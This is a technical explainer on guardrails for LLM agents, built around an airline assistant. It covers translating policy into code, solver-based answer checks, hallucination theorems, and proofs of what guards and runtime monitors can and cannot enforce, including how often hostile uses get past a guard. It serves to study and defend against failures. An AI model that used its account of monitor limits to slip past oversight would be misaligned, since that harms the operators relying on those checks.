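The airline policy in τ²-Bench seems relatively easy to translate into code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned it into 16 rules in a single step, and these gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 handwritten tests. By contrast, *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

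A translation can also be far too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate the 88 medical rules from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar. They added some restrictions from that study's code, then replayed recorded runs through the new policy.

The new policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs on ordinary tasks in which the guarded agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy covers more than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues had coded. But those tasks were not designed to provoke violations, and a policy that stops nearly every change to a medical record would make the assistant useless for much of its work. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

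### Finding the errors before launch

Software can detect some faulty rules without interpreting the policy. Yu and colleagues' compiler, NOMOS, has a model read the policy five times and propose rules, then compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments. This comparison found defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%).

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
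| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Refers to an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |

The first defect came from the instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two that perform the login, so no customer could have got past this step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

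Checks of this kind don't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Suppose the airline lets its staff see a passenger's meal choice, but the translated rule gives them the passenger's whole record. Habib and colleagues report that structural tests in their earlier system caught only 9.2% of planted errors of this type.

They therefore translate each rule back into English and have a model compare the result with the original sentence. The comparison can show, for example, that "staff may see the passenger's record" grants more than "staff may see the passenger's meal choice". This method, together with a few fixed checks, flagged about 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review and found 26 of the 31 errors. Roughly a third of the flagged sentences contained an error. Correcting these errors would raise the chance that a 50-sentence policy is fully correct from about 11% to 70%, again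 assuming independent errors.

AutoCedar settles what the policy should mean before a model writes it. Vatsa and colleagues divide the requirements into small conditions, and a person or a second model approves each one. From these conditions, the software calculates a floor, the requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, beyond which it must deny every request. For cancellations, the floor might be an owner cancelling an unflown ticket, and the ceiling would exclude anyone but the owner.

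A solver then compares the model's policy with both limits. If the policy is too loose or too strict, the solver can return a request that the policy handles wrongly, and the model tries again. With this process, 89.0% of the 200 policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 66.0% for direct generation. On requests from three other sets of requirements, AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of 270 correctly, while directly generated policies decided 109 of 253 correctly. Each count excludes requests that that system's vocabulary could not express.

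The solver can't correct a mistake in what the reviewer approved. If the vocabulary records that someone owns a ticket but not which ticket, a policy that matches the approved conditions would still let any ticket owner cancel anyone's ticket.

Replaying old conversations can expose errors that appear only in use. A telecom company's instructions said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model translated this into a rule that blocked payment requests whenever the bill was overdue, which is the only time they are allowed. Yu and colleagues ran the rule on recorded conversations in which the unguarded agent had completed its task, and it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A rate this high shows that something is wrong with the rule. A few refusals would not, because a successful conversation may still contain some calls that a correct rule should block.

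Replaying conversations and translating rules back into English both miss clauses that have no rule. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 40 violations got past the finished guardrail, and 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. To find such gaps, someone has to go through the original policy clause by clause and note which rule, judge model or person enforces each one.

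## Can guardrails stop false statements?

The airline forbids its assistant to state any fact that is absent from the airline's records. Software probably can't enforce this rule for free text. It can check several narrower properties of an answer, but none of them guarantees that the answer is true.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a passenger flew from Rome to Oslo this morning and now asks for a refund on ticket 417, which also covers the flight home. The airport hasn't yet sent the morning's departures to the booking database, so the database still lists the ticket as unused. The assistant answers `{"ticket":417,"flown":false,"refund_due":true}`.

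| Property | What it requires | This answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well formed | The answer fits the schema | Yes |
| Consistent with the rules | The answer contradicts none of the airline's rules | Yes, because the rules allow refunds on unused tickets |
| Supported by a source | The booking record backs the answer | Yes, the record lists the ticket as unused |
| True | The answer matches what happened | No, the passenger has flown the outward leg |

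A statement can also have other combinations of these properties. A lucky guess is true but has no support. The refund rules don't mention suitcases, so they are consistent with the statement that a suitcase may weigh 23 kg but don't support it.

One part of a source can support an answer while another part contradicts it. *VAKRA* (2026), a test for agents that combine databases and documents, uses a judge model to decide whether an answer is "grounded", meaning supported by a given text. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that rephrases a passage counts as grounded even if other parts of the document contradict it.

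*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that retrieves policy documents to answer students' questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness (whether the retrieved text supports the answer) but 1.24 for correctness. An answer can repeat a passage faithfully and still be wrong if the passage is incomplete or concerns a different case.

### Checking an answer with a solver

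Automated Reasoning checks, a service that AWS released in August 2025, tests whether an answer follows from a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works. Nearly all of them work at AWS.

The service first prepares the policy:

1. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and logical rules.
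2. The software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules.
3. People can then inspect the rules, run test cases and correct mistakes.

It then checks each answer from the chatbot:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim.
2. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Agent-C uses for tool calls, checks whether the three translations agree.
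3. The solver compares the claim with the rules.

An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. Four yes-or-no variables are enough for one of their examples: $O$ means that the flight operated, $T$ that the passenger travelled, $D$ that the airline denied the passenger boarding, and $R$ that the passenger is entitled to a refund. The language model produced these two rules, among others:

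$$(O \land \lnot T) \to \lnot R$$

$$D \to R$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lnot$ and $\to$ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". Under the first rule, a passenger who misses a flight that operated gets no refund. Under the second, a passenger the airline turned away gets a refund.

A passenger writes that the flight left without them because the airline denied them boarding, and the chatbot says they can get a refund. The premises are $O \land \lnot T \land D$ and the claim is $R$. The first rule requires $\lnot R$ and the second requires $R$, so the premises can't all be true under these rules. The system reports "Impossible" and returns both rules.

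The chatbot was right, and the mistake was in the translation. Ryanair's policy opens with the general statement and lists the exceptions later, but the language model translated the general statement without them. A reviewer could repair the first rule by adding the exception:

$$(O \land \lnot T \land \lnot D) \to \lnot R$$

Let $M$ be the two rules after this repair. The solver checks whether the claim can be true together with $M$ and the premises, and then whether its negation can.

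| Answer | Premises | Claim | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The airline denied you boarding, so you get a refund" | $O \land \lnot T \land D$ | $R$ | Yes | No | Valid |
| "The airline denied you boarding, so you get no refund" | $O \land \lnot T \land D$ | $\lnot R$ | No | Yes | Invalid |
| "You didn't travel, so you get no refund" | $\lnot T$ | $\lnot R$ | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

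"Satisfiable" means the answer is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them. For such answers, the system returns one scenario that makes the claim true and one that makes it false. In the last row, the passenger gets no refund if the flight operated and the airline would have let them board, but gets one if the airline denied them boarding. The chatbot can use these scenarios to add the missing condition.

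A solver is especially useful when several conditions interact. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and a chatbot says that this isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the answer correct, because the ordinary price for pensioners is $35.75 with tax. They rejected buying credit, which reduces the discount from 40% to 25%. The solver found that $15 of credit costs $9 and brings the total to $35.34.

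### Where the translation can fail

The solver reasons correctly about the formulas it receives, but language models write the formulas for both the policy and the answer.

*Position* (2026) argues that a system can still certify its results if a language model does the translating and a reliable symbolic program does the checking. This works well in mathematics, where people have usually written the definitions and theorems in formal language beforehand. But a passenger reads the chatbot's English sentence, and the symbolic program has checked only a translation of it.

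By default, the AWS service gives a firm verdict only if all three translations agree. It labels answers below the chosen level of agreement "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS", according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. In An and colleagues' main test, requiring agreement cut the share of wrong answers that the system approved from 4.8% to 1.8%. This requirement doesn't help when all three models misread a sentence in the same way.

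The rules may also lack a variable for something that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. The service may label this claim "Valid" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. In the refund example, $D$ doesn't record why the airline denied boarding, so the service would also label as "Valid" a statement that a passenger turned away for being drunk is due a refund.

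Some policies are ambiguous. Ryanair's says passengers may get a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether those who take the delayed flight qualify. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) exposes such ambiguity by translating a requirement into logic several times and comparing the results with a solver. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula into English and back into logic, then use a solver to compare the two formulas. A difference shows that at least one step went wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that the first translation was right.

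Human review of the rules helps. Before anyone corrected the Ryanair rules, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 others. After several hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the others. The reviewers had used some of these test cases while making the corrections, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new questions. The test is also small, so a system that approves 10% of wrong answers would still have about a 15% chance of approving none out of 18.

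### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises the service without defining "verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) uses almost the same wording.

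An and colleagues report more than 99% on a measure they call soundness, which is probably the closest match to the advertised number. They took a public set of questions about policy documents and created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory answers. They ran 563 question-answer pairs through the system three times each, using rules that no person had corrected.

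| | Correct answers | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

Soundness is one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions:

$$1 - \frac{10}{1689} = 99.4\%$$

A system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The AWS system approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

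The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If 950 of every 1,000 answers were correct and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong one, and withhold approval from more than 800 correct answers.

An and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a wrong approval can do more harm than a delay, and that a withheld answer can go back to the chatbot or on to an employee. They had a language model use the system's feedback to rewrite rejected answers about the policies of six businesses. After three rounds, the system approved 46% of answers, up from 9%. The system itself decided which answers were valid, so these figures don't measure how many were correct.

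AWS hasn't released the altered data set, and its own researchers ran the test, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. The mechanically altered answers may also differ from the mistakes that language models make, as An and colleagues acknowledge.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The service accepts only English and can't check text while it streams. It returns a verdict but doesn't block anything, so the airline's own code must control whether the passenger sees the answer.

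AWS has since applied automated reasoning to agents' actions. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, now in preview, that checks agents' tool calls. Delta Air Lines plans to use it. Tool calls already have a formal structure, so the service doesn't have to translate prose into logic, as a check on a chatbot's answers does.

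### Checking support with a learned model

A learned model can also check whether the retrieved text supports an answer. Some checkers, such as RefChecker, first break the answer into separate claims. Learned checkers can work with any document and don't need a set of rules, but they also make mistakes.

An and colleagues ran several of these checks on the same 1,689 decisions. Most used Claude models from 2025.

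| Check | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | All decisions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS system, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| AWS system, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three judge models, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| One judge model with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, checks each part of the answer | 15.2% | 70.6% | 75.3% |
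| RefChecker | 24.6% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

The checks that approve more correct answers also approve more wrong ones. When the AWS system used only one translation, it performed much like three judge models that had to agree. The table therefore doesn't show that a solver would catch more errors than a judge model that approves equally few answers.

The checks differed more when a language model could keep rewriting a rejected answer. An and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts and included 14 questions that the source text couldn't answer. The AWS system approved an answer to one of these. The three judge models approved answers to nine, while FACTS Grounding and a single judge model approved answers to all 14. An airline that lets its chatbot retry until an answer passes a learned check may therefore end up with an invented answer.

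Average scores can also hide disagreements about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.67 for groundedness, almost the same as the human raters' 1.63. But their agreement on individual answers was only 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For correctness, agreement was 0.14, and GPT-5.4's average score was higher than the human raters' (1.44 against 1.24).

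### Answers taken from records

The airline can instead limit what the assistant may state. Suppose it keeps its flight information in a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two items by a named relation:

- flight 212, departs from, Rome
- flight 212, arrives in, Oslo
- flight 221, status, cancelled

The assistant is allowed to answer only by choosing a stored entry. A mask like the one for ticket numbers can remove any token that doesn't lead to an entry, so the assistant can't state that flight 212 departs from Paris. It can still choose the wrong entry. A passenger who asks about flight 212 might see only "cancelled", copied correctly from the entry for a different flight. As with ticket numbers, the rule must also let the assistant decline to answer.

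A looser restriction controls only which sources the agent may consult. *VAKRA* labels each tool call by the type of source it uses, and ordinary code then checks whether the agent consulted a forbidden one. This check is exact, but it doesn't test whether the agent accurately reported what it found. An agent can also fail the check and still give the right answer.

With a fixed template, like the cancellation summary that code fills in from the database, the model doesn't write the sentence. The AWS service uses templates to show reviewers its logical rules in plain English, because a language model might introduce errors.

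Templates prevent copying errors, but the model may still have to choose the template and the record. Suppose it chooses correctly 98% of the time and 1% of the records are out of date. If these errors are independent, about 97% of the messages will be right. A better language model could choose records more accurately, but only more frequent updates would fix the outdated ones.

### A statistical reason for false statements

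Two theoretical results concern falsehoods that arise when a model generates text on its own. Both depend on strong assumptions, although they are often cited as proof that language models must make things up.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from general rules. An example is which passenger sat in seat 14C on a particular flight. They make these assumptions:

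- The training documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one such fact each.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- The model is calibrated, which here means that it produces each kind of statement about as often as ordinary text does.
- Among the statements absent from the training data, each is on average equally likely to be true.

Their argument builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore produce statements that aren't in its training data about 20% of the time. Nothing in that data shows which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so most of the model's new statements will be false.

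Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents $n$. For at least 99% of possible training sets,

$$\text{false statements} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear once, the miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a billion possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0000003 − 0.007, so at least 17% of the model's statements about such facts will be false. If the miscalibration were 0.20, the bound would be negative and would no longer guarantee a minimum rate of false statements.

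The result doesn't predict a model's actual error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in tests that the effects of single-occurrence facts and miscalibration on the rate of false statements vary a great deal with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

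The bound also leaves out much of what an airline's assistant does. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or about facts that appear often in its training data. They also see no statistical reason for errors that software can detect by comparing an answer with a source text, because the software can filter those answers out. They consider their result a reason to consult a database of facts during generation. An assistant with the booking record in its prompt, for example, doesn't have to guess who sat in seat 14C.

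### An argument from computability

In a more general argument, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that always produces an answer. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which some other program could compute. A model "hallucinates" if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof lists all the models of a given kind, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then chooses each correct answer so that it differs from what one of the models gives:

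| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 1 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | No | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Model 0 gets question 0 wrong, model 1 gets question 1 wrong, and so on. More training doesn't help because the list already includes the model that results from it. If answers can be any text, the proof can also make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 0 to n, so each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

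The proof lists the models before it defines the correct answers, which limits its practical relevance. It shows that no model can be right about every possible set of correct answers, but not that every model must fail on a particular set, such as the owners of the airline's tickets. A simple lookup program can report those owners exactly as the database lists them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which presents the same argument, acknowledges that the proof needs a set of correct answers defined independently of the models. Amer and colleagues discuss a separate limit, which is that no algorithm can decide whether any given statement of arithmetic is true.

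The proof also doesn't establish how often a model errs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors occur on infinitely many inputs but argues that they can be very rare in use. For instance, a model might fail only on messages longer than any customer will write.

A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error because each of their questions has only one correct output. But an airline assistant that admits it doesn't know does much less harm than one that promises a refund the passenger can't have. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that false statements are inevitable. Their bound applies only to calibrated models, and a model that declined whenever it lacked the facts would not be calibrated, because ordinary text seldom admits ignorance. Developers can train a model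 to decline more often when it lacks the facts.

An assistant that always declines to answer is useless. The airline can limit refusals by having code send a fixed reply only when its records contain no answer. That wouldn't have helped with ticket 417, because the database did contain an answer, but it was out of date.

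## What can be proved about guardrails, and what cannot?

A guardrail can enforce some rules without ever making a mistake, but for other rules no program can avoid mistakes. In a November 2026 preprint, Amer and colleagues gave a condition that distinguishes the two kinds of rule. The preprint draws mostly on known theorems, the oldest from 1931, but it applies them to language models, and its central proof is short.

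### An exact guard needs a decidable policy

The proof uses a simplified model of a chatbot. A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a seed into a finite string, where the seed fixes every random choice in sampling. A generator is full if it can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and seed. The policy is the set of forbidden outputs, and all other outputs are permitted.

A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the finished output and always answers "block" or "pass". A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, and a permissive guard passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive. An exact guard is both sound and permissive.

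A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and always work out correctly, in a finite time, whether the policy forbids it. For a full generator, Amer and colleagues prove two statements:

- An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
- If the policy is undecidable, any sound guard also blocks an infinite number of permitted outputs, and any permissive guard lets through an infinite number of forbidden ones.

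Half of the first statement is easy to prove. If an algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy, a guard can run it on each output and block the ones that do.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard. The following procedure then decides whether any string $w$ is forbidden:

1. Go through all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order and run the generator on each.
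2. Stop at the first pair that produces $w$.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with $w$. The string is forbidden if the guard blocks it and permitted if the guard passes it.

The search always ends because a full generator produces $w$ for at least one pair, and the answer is correct because the guard is exact. The policy is therefore decidable. Decidability sets no time limit, so the search might still take too long to be practical.

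For the second statement, take an undecidable policy and run the same procedure with any guard. Suppose it gave the wrong answer for only three strings. A programmer could store those strings in a table and reverse the answer for each. The corrected procedure would always be right, so the policy would be decidable, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so the original procedure must make infinitely many. The proof only requires that such a table exist, not that anyone know which strings belong in it.

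A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it can err only by blocking permitted ones. A permissive guard can err only by passing forbidden outputs.

The theorem also covers judge models, because they are programs too. If a policy is undecidable, every guard that makes random choices has at least one output on which it is wrong with probability 1/2 or more. Running the guard many times and taking the majority verdict doesn't remove this limit, because the combined procedure is also a guard that makes random choices.

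If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, there is also no algorithm that can determine, for every guard, whether its code is sound. Programmers can still prove that particular guards are sound, or write the rules in a restricted language. AWS can analyse Cedar policies partly because Cedar has no loops.

Amer and colleagues also argue that blocking too much isn't necessarily safe. If the airline forbids medical advice, a cautious guard that blocks everything resembling it might withhold "If you have chest pain, tell the crew now." The theorem only counts strings, so it doesn't show that any of the blocked ones matter, but a proof of soundness doesn't show that blocking them is harmless.

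### Which policies are decidable?

Small changes to a policy can make it undecidable, as the arithmetic and program examples in this table show.

| The policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A finite automaton reads the text once |
| Texts with wrongly nested brackets | Yes | A parser with a stack can check them |
| False sentences of arithmetic that use addition but not multiplication | Yes | Presburger published a method in 1930 |
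| False sentences of arithmetic that use both | No | Gödel's theorem of 1931 |
| Programs that delete a booking in their first 1,000 steps on a given input | Yes | Run the program for 1,000 steps |
| Programs that ever delete a booking on that input | No | The halting problem |

A single calculation, such as 340 − 60 = 280, is easy to check, but no finite set of examples can confirm a sentence about all whole numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without listing a false one. An exact guard therefore cannot exist, because a program could produce such a list by going through every sentence and printing those the guard passes.

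Changing the model instead of adding a guard doesn't avoid this limit. Amer and colleagues prove that a generator that writes only true sentences of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones.

The result about programs goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, the new program runs forever, and if it wouldn't, the new program stops. Given its own text, the new program would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so the checker can't exist.

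Now suppose the airline's assistant writes scripts for the staff, and a guard reads each script before it runs. Take any program $M$ and consider this script:

1. Run $M$ without touching any bookings.
2. Delete all bookings.

Suppose a script runs a program $M$ and then deletes some bookings, so it deletes them only if $M$ stops. A guard that could always determine whether such scripts would delete a booking could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The guard could block every script that contains a deletion command, but it would also block scripts that never reach the command.

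In 1953 Henry Rice generalised Turing's result to all rules about what a program returns, as long as some programs break the rule and others don't. Amer and colleagues restate Rice's theorem for actions, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

Anyone can confirm that a harmful script is harmful by running it on a copy of the database until it deletes something. But a script that has deleted nothing after a week might still do so later, so this test cannot prove the safety of every safe script, however long it runs.

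A company might also want to forbid messages that lead the reader to do harm. Amer and colleagues prove that this policy is undecidable too, but only for an imaginary reader who exactly carries out any program hidden in a message, with unlimited time and memory. Real customers don't read messages this way, and the researchers stress that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

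A guard must judge the airline's script from its text, but a monitor checks each action as the script runs and can block it before it happens. If the rule forbids calls to the function that deletes bookings, the monitor stops the script just before any such call. The monitor enforces this rule exactly, because it blocks every deletion and stops only scripts that attempt one. No guard can do the same by reading scripts in advance.

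In general, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. Amer and colleagues' proof of this is much like that of their theorem about guards. In practice, the monitor must also observe every action and be able to stop it, as must any check on an agent's tool calls.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) proved that a guard that checks a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies. A monitor can also enforce some undecidable policies, because it waits until the forbidden event is about to happen.

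A monitor that stops a script only when it attempts a forbidden call can leave a task half done. Suppose a script is meant to move 200 passengers to another flight but attempts a forbidden call after the first 120. The monitor stops it there, and someone has to move the other 80 passengers or undo the changes. A check that rejects the script before it runs avoids this problem.

A monitor loses its advantage over a guard when the rule forbids certain text. A monitor can detect that the assistant is about to send an email. But if the rule forbids false statements in emails, the monitor has to evaluate the text before it goes out, which is the same problem a guard has. If the email contains a program, a second monitor on the recipient's computer can track what that program does.

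### What a monitor can achieve by stopping an agent

Schneider found in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in a run and cannot be undone by anything the program does later. "Cancel a ticket only for its owner" is a safety property, because the violation is complete once the program cancels a ticket for anyone else.

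"After every cancellation, the passenger eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property. However long the passenger has waited, the refund could still come at the next step, so the rule is not violated at any particular step. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but it can't make the seller serve the customer. The airline could similarly block every action by its assistant after a cancellation except paying the refund, but the assistant could still do nothing, leaving the passenger without the money.

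A deadline creates a definite point of violation but may not help. If the assistant must pay the refund within ten steps, the monitor can stop it after nine. The assistant then never takes a tenth step without paying, so it hasn't broken the rule, but the passenger still has no refund. If the deadline is ten days, the monitor can't enforce it at all, because the ten days will pass even if the assistant is stopped.

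Rules against leaking information pose a different problem, because a monitor can't always detect a leak from the one run it observes. In the medical-note example, the standard message to the outside company reveals something only because the assistant would not have sent it if the note had said something else. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare several possible runs. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside messages once the assistant has opened a medical note.

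Stop-only monitors are easy to combine. If one enforces the ownership rule and another the refund limit, running both enforces both rules, because stopping a program earlier never breaks a safety property.

Schneider also noted that monitors can't enforce every safety property, and the ten-day deadline is an example. Hamlen and colleagues later described further limits, including that a monitor can break a rule by stepping in. Suppose the assistant must send a written confirmation before a conversation ends. If it tries to end the conversation without one, a monitor that can only end conversations can't make it comply, because stepping in would break the same rule.

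A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose the assistant reports that it no longer needs a reserved seat, and the airline sells the seat to someone else. If the assistant then issues a boarding pass for that seat, and the monitor can't block the pass, two passengers have the same seat. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the report, whether the assistant would ever use the seat again. In general, that is as hard as the halting problem. The airline can avoid the need for this prediction by removing the assistant's access to the seat before selling it.

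Changing a program before it runs can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence must not affect what an untrusted program does. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A programmer can enforce it by altering the program so that every list of files it receives leaves out the secret one. Similarly, the airline can stop the medical note from affecting the assistant's behaviour by never giving the assistant the note.

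### Monitors that drop or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors with more powers. Some can drop single actions and let the program continue, others can add actions of their own, and edit automata can do both.

A monitor that enforces a rule can be judged by two requirements, soundness and transparency. Soundness means that whatever finally happens must obey the rule. Transparency means that the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeys the rule. In the strictest version of transparency, the monitor must let each action of a valid run through, unchanged, before it looks at the next.

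If a program may attempt any sequence of actions, a monitor with the extra powers can still enforce only safety properties under this strict version. The refund rule shows why. When the assistant cancels a ticket, the monitor could let the call through and wait, but the assistant might then stop without issuing a refund. If the monitor adds a refund immediately, it changes the runs in which the assistant was about to issue one anyway, and the passenger gets two refunds.

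One solution is to know more about the program. If every conversation is certain to end with a call to `close_case`, the monitor can wait for that call and insert any missing refund just before it. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar monitor for programs that acquire, use and release a resource. If the rule requires at least one use and the program is about to release the resource without using it, the monitor inserts a use before the release.

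Another solution is to allow changes that make no practical difference. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of San Francisco's cable cars. Passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. The monitor can therefore add "show ticket to driver" at once when someone boards without having shown a ticket. The airline can treat refunds the same way if each one has a reference number and the payment system ignores a second refund with the same number.

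Dropping actions lets a monitor enforce some rules that it couldn't enforce only by adding them. Suppose users must log in with a password, and logging in without one and then with one has the same effect as logging in with one alone. The monitor can drop the first login and wait. If the second follows, the effect is the same as if the monitor had dropped nothing. If it doesn't, the monitor has let nothing improper through. A monitor that can only drop actions still can't enforce the cable-car rule.

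These powers are harder to use with an agent that waits for the result of each tool call before it chooses the next. If the monitor drops a call, it must still send the agent some reply, which may change what the agent does. The monitor also can't add an action it is unable to carry out, such as paying a refund when it has no login for the payment system.

### Where the impossibility results don't apply

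Services limit the length of a chatbot's answers, so real chatbots are not full generators. The set of forbidden outputs is then finite, and a guard could in principle look up every answer in a table. An exact guard therefore always exists, but it may be useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5107}$ possible token sequences, far too many to store.

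Someone would also have to find the correct entries. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because anyone could measure a string's length, produce the guard for that length and run it on the string. The proof doesn't rule out finding the guard for one particular limit, or even finding it with little computation.

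The impossibility results also hold for generators that are not full, as long as they can write all the strings used in the proof, such as the deletion script for every possible program $M$. A length limit also excludes most of these strings.

Restricting what a model may write can make a policy decidable. If every script stops within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the script's text, the guard can run it on a copy of the database and see what it does. Requiring a particular format, such as JSON, doesn't help by itself, because scripts are just as hard to predict if the format still allows unlimited loops.

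Undecidability alone also implies no minimum error rate for a guard in use. Some finite set of outputs covers all but one in a million of the answers the chatbot actually gives. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted answer at most once in a million answers. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, although no general method can build it for every policy and every such set. Testing is the only way to learn how often a particular guard fails.

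### A low average error and a determined attacker

Average error rates can hide failures that attackers cause on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a use of the chatbot is hostile, $\sigma$ the probability that a hostile use gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss from such an output. Then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

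Suppose the airline's chatbot handles a million uses, of which 1 in 10,000 is hostile, and 2% of the hostile ones succeed. The expected number of failures is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.02 = 2$$

If each failure costs at least €5,000, the airline should expect to lose at least €10,000. If the 100 hostile attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

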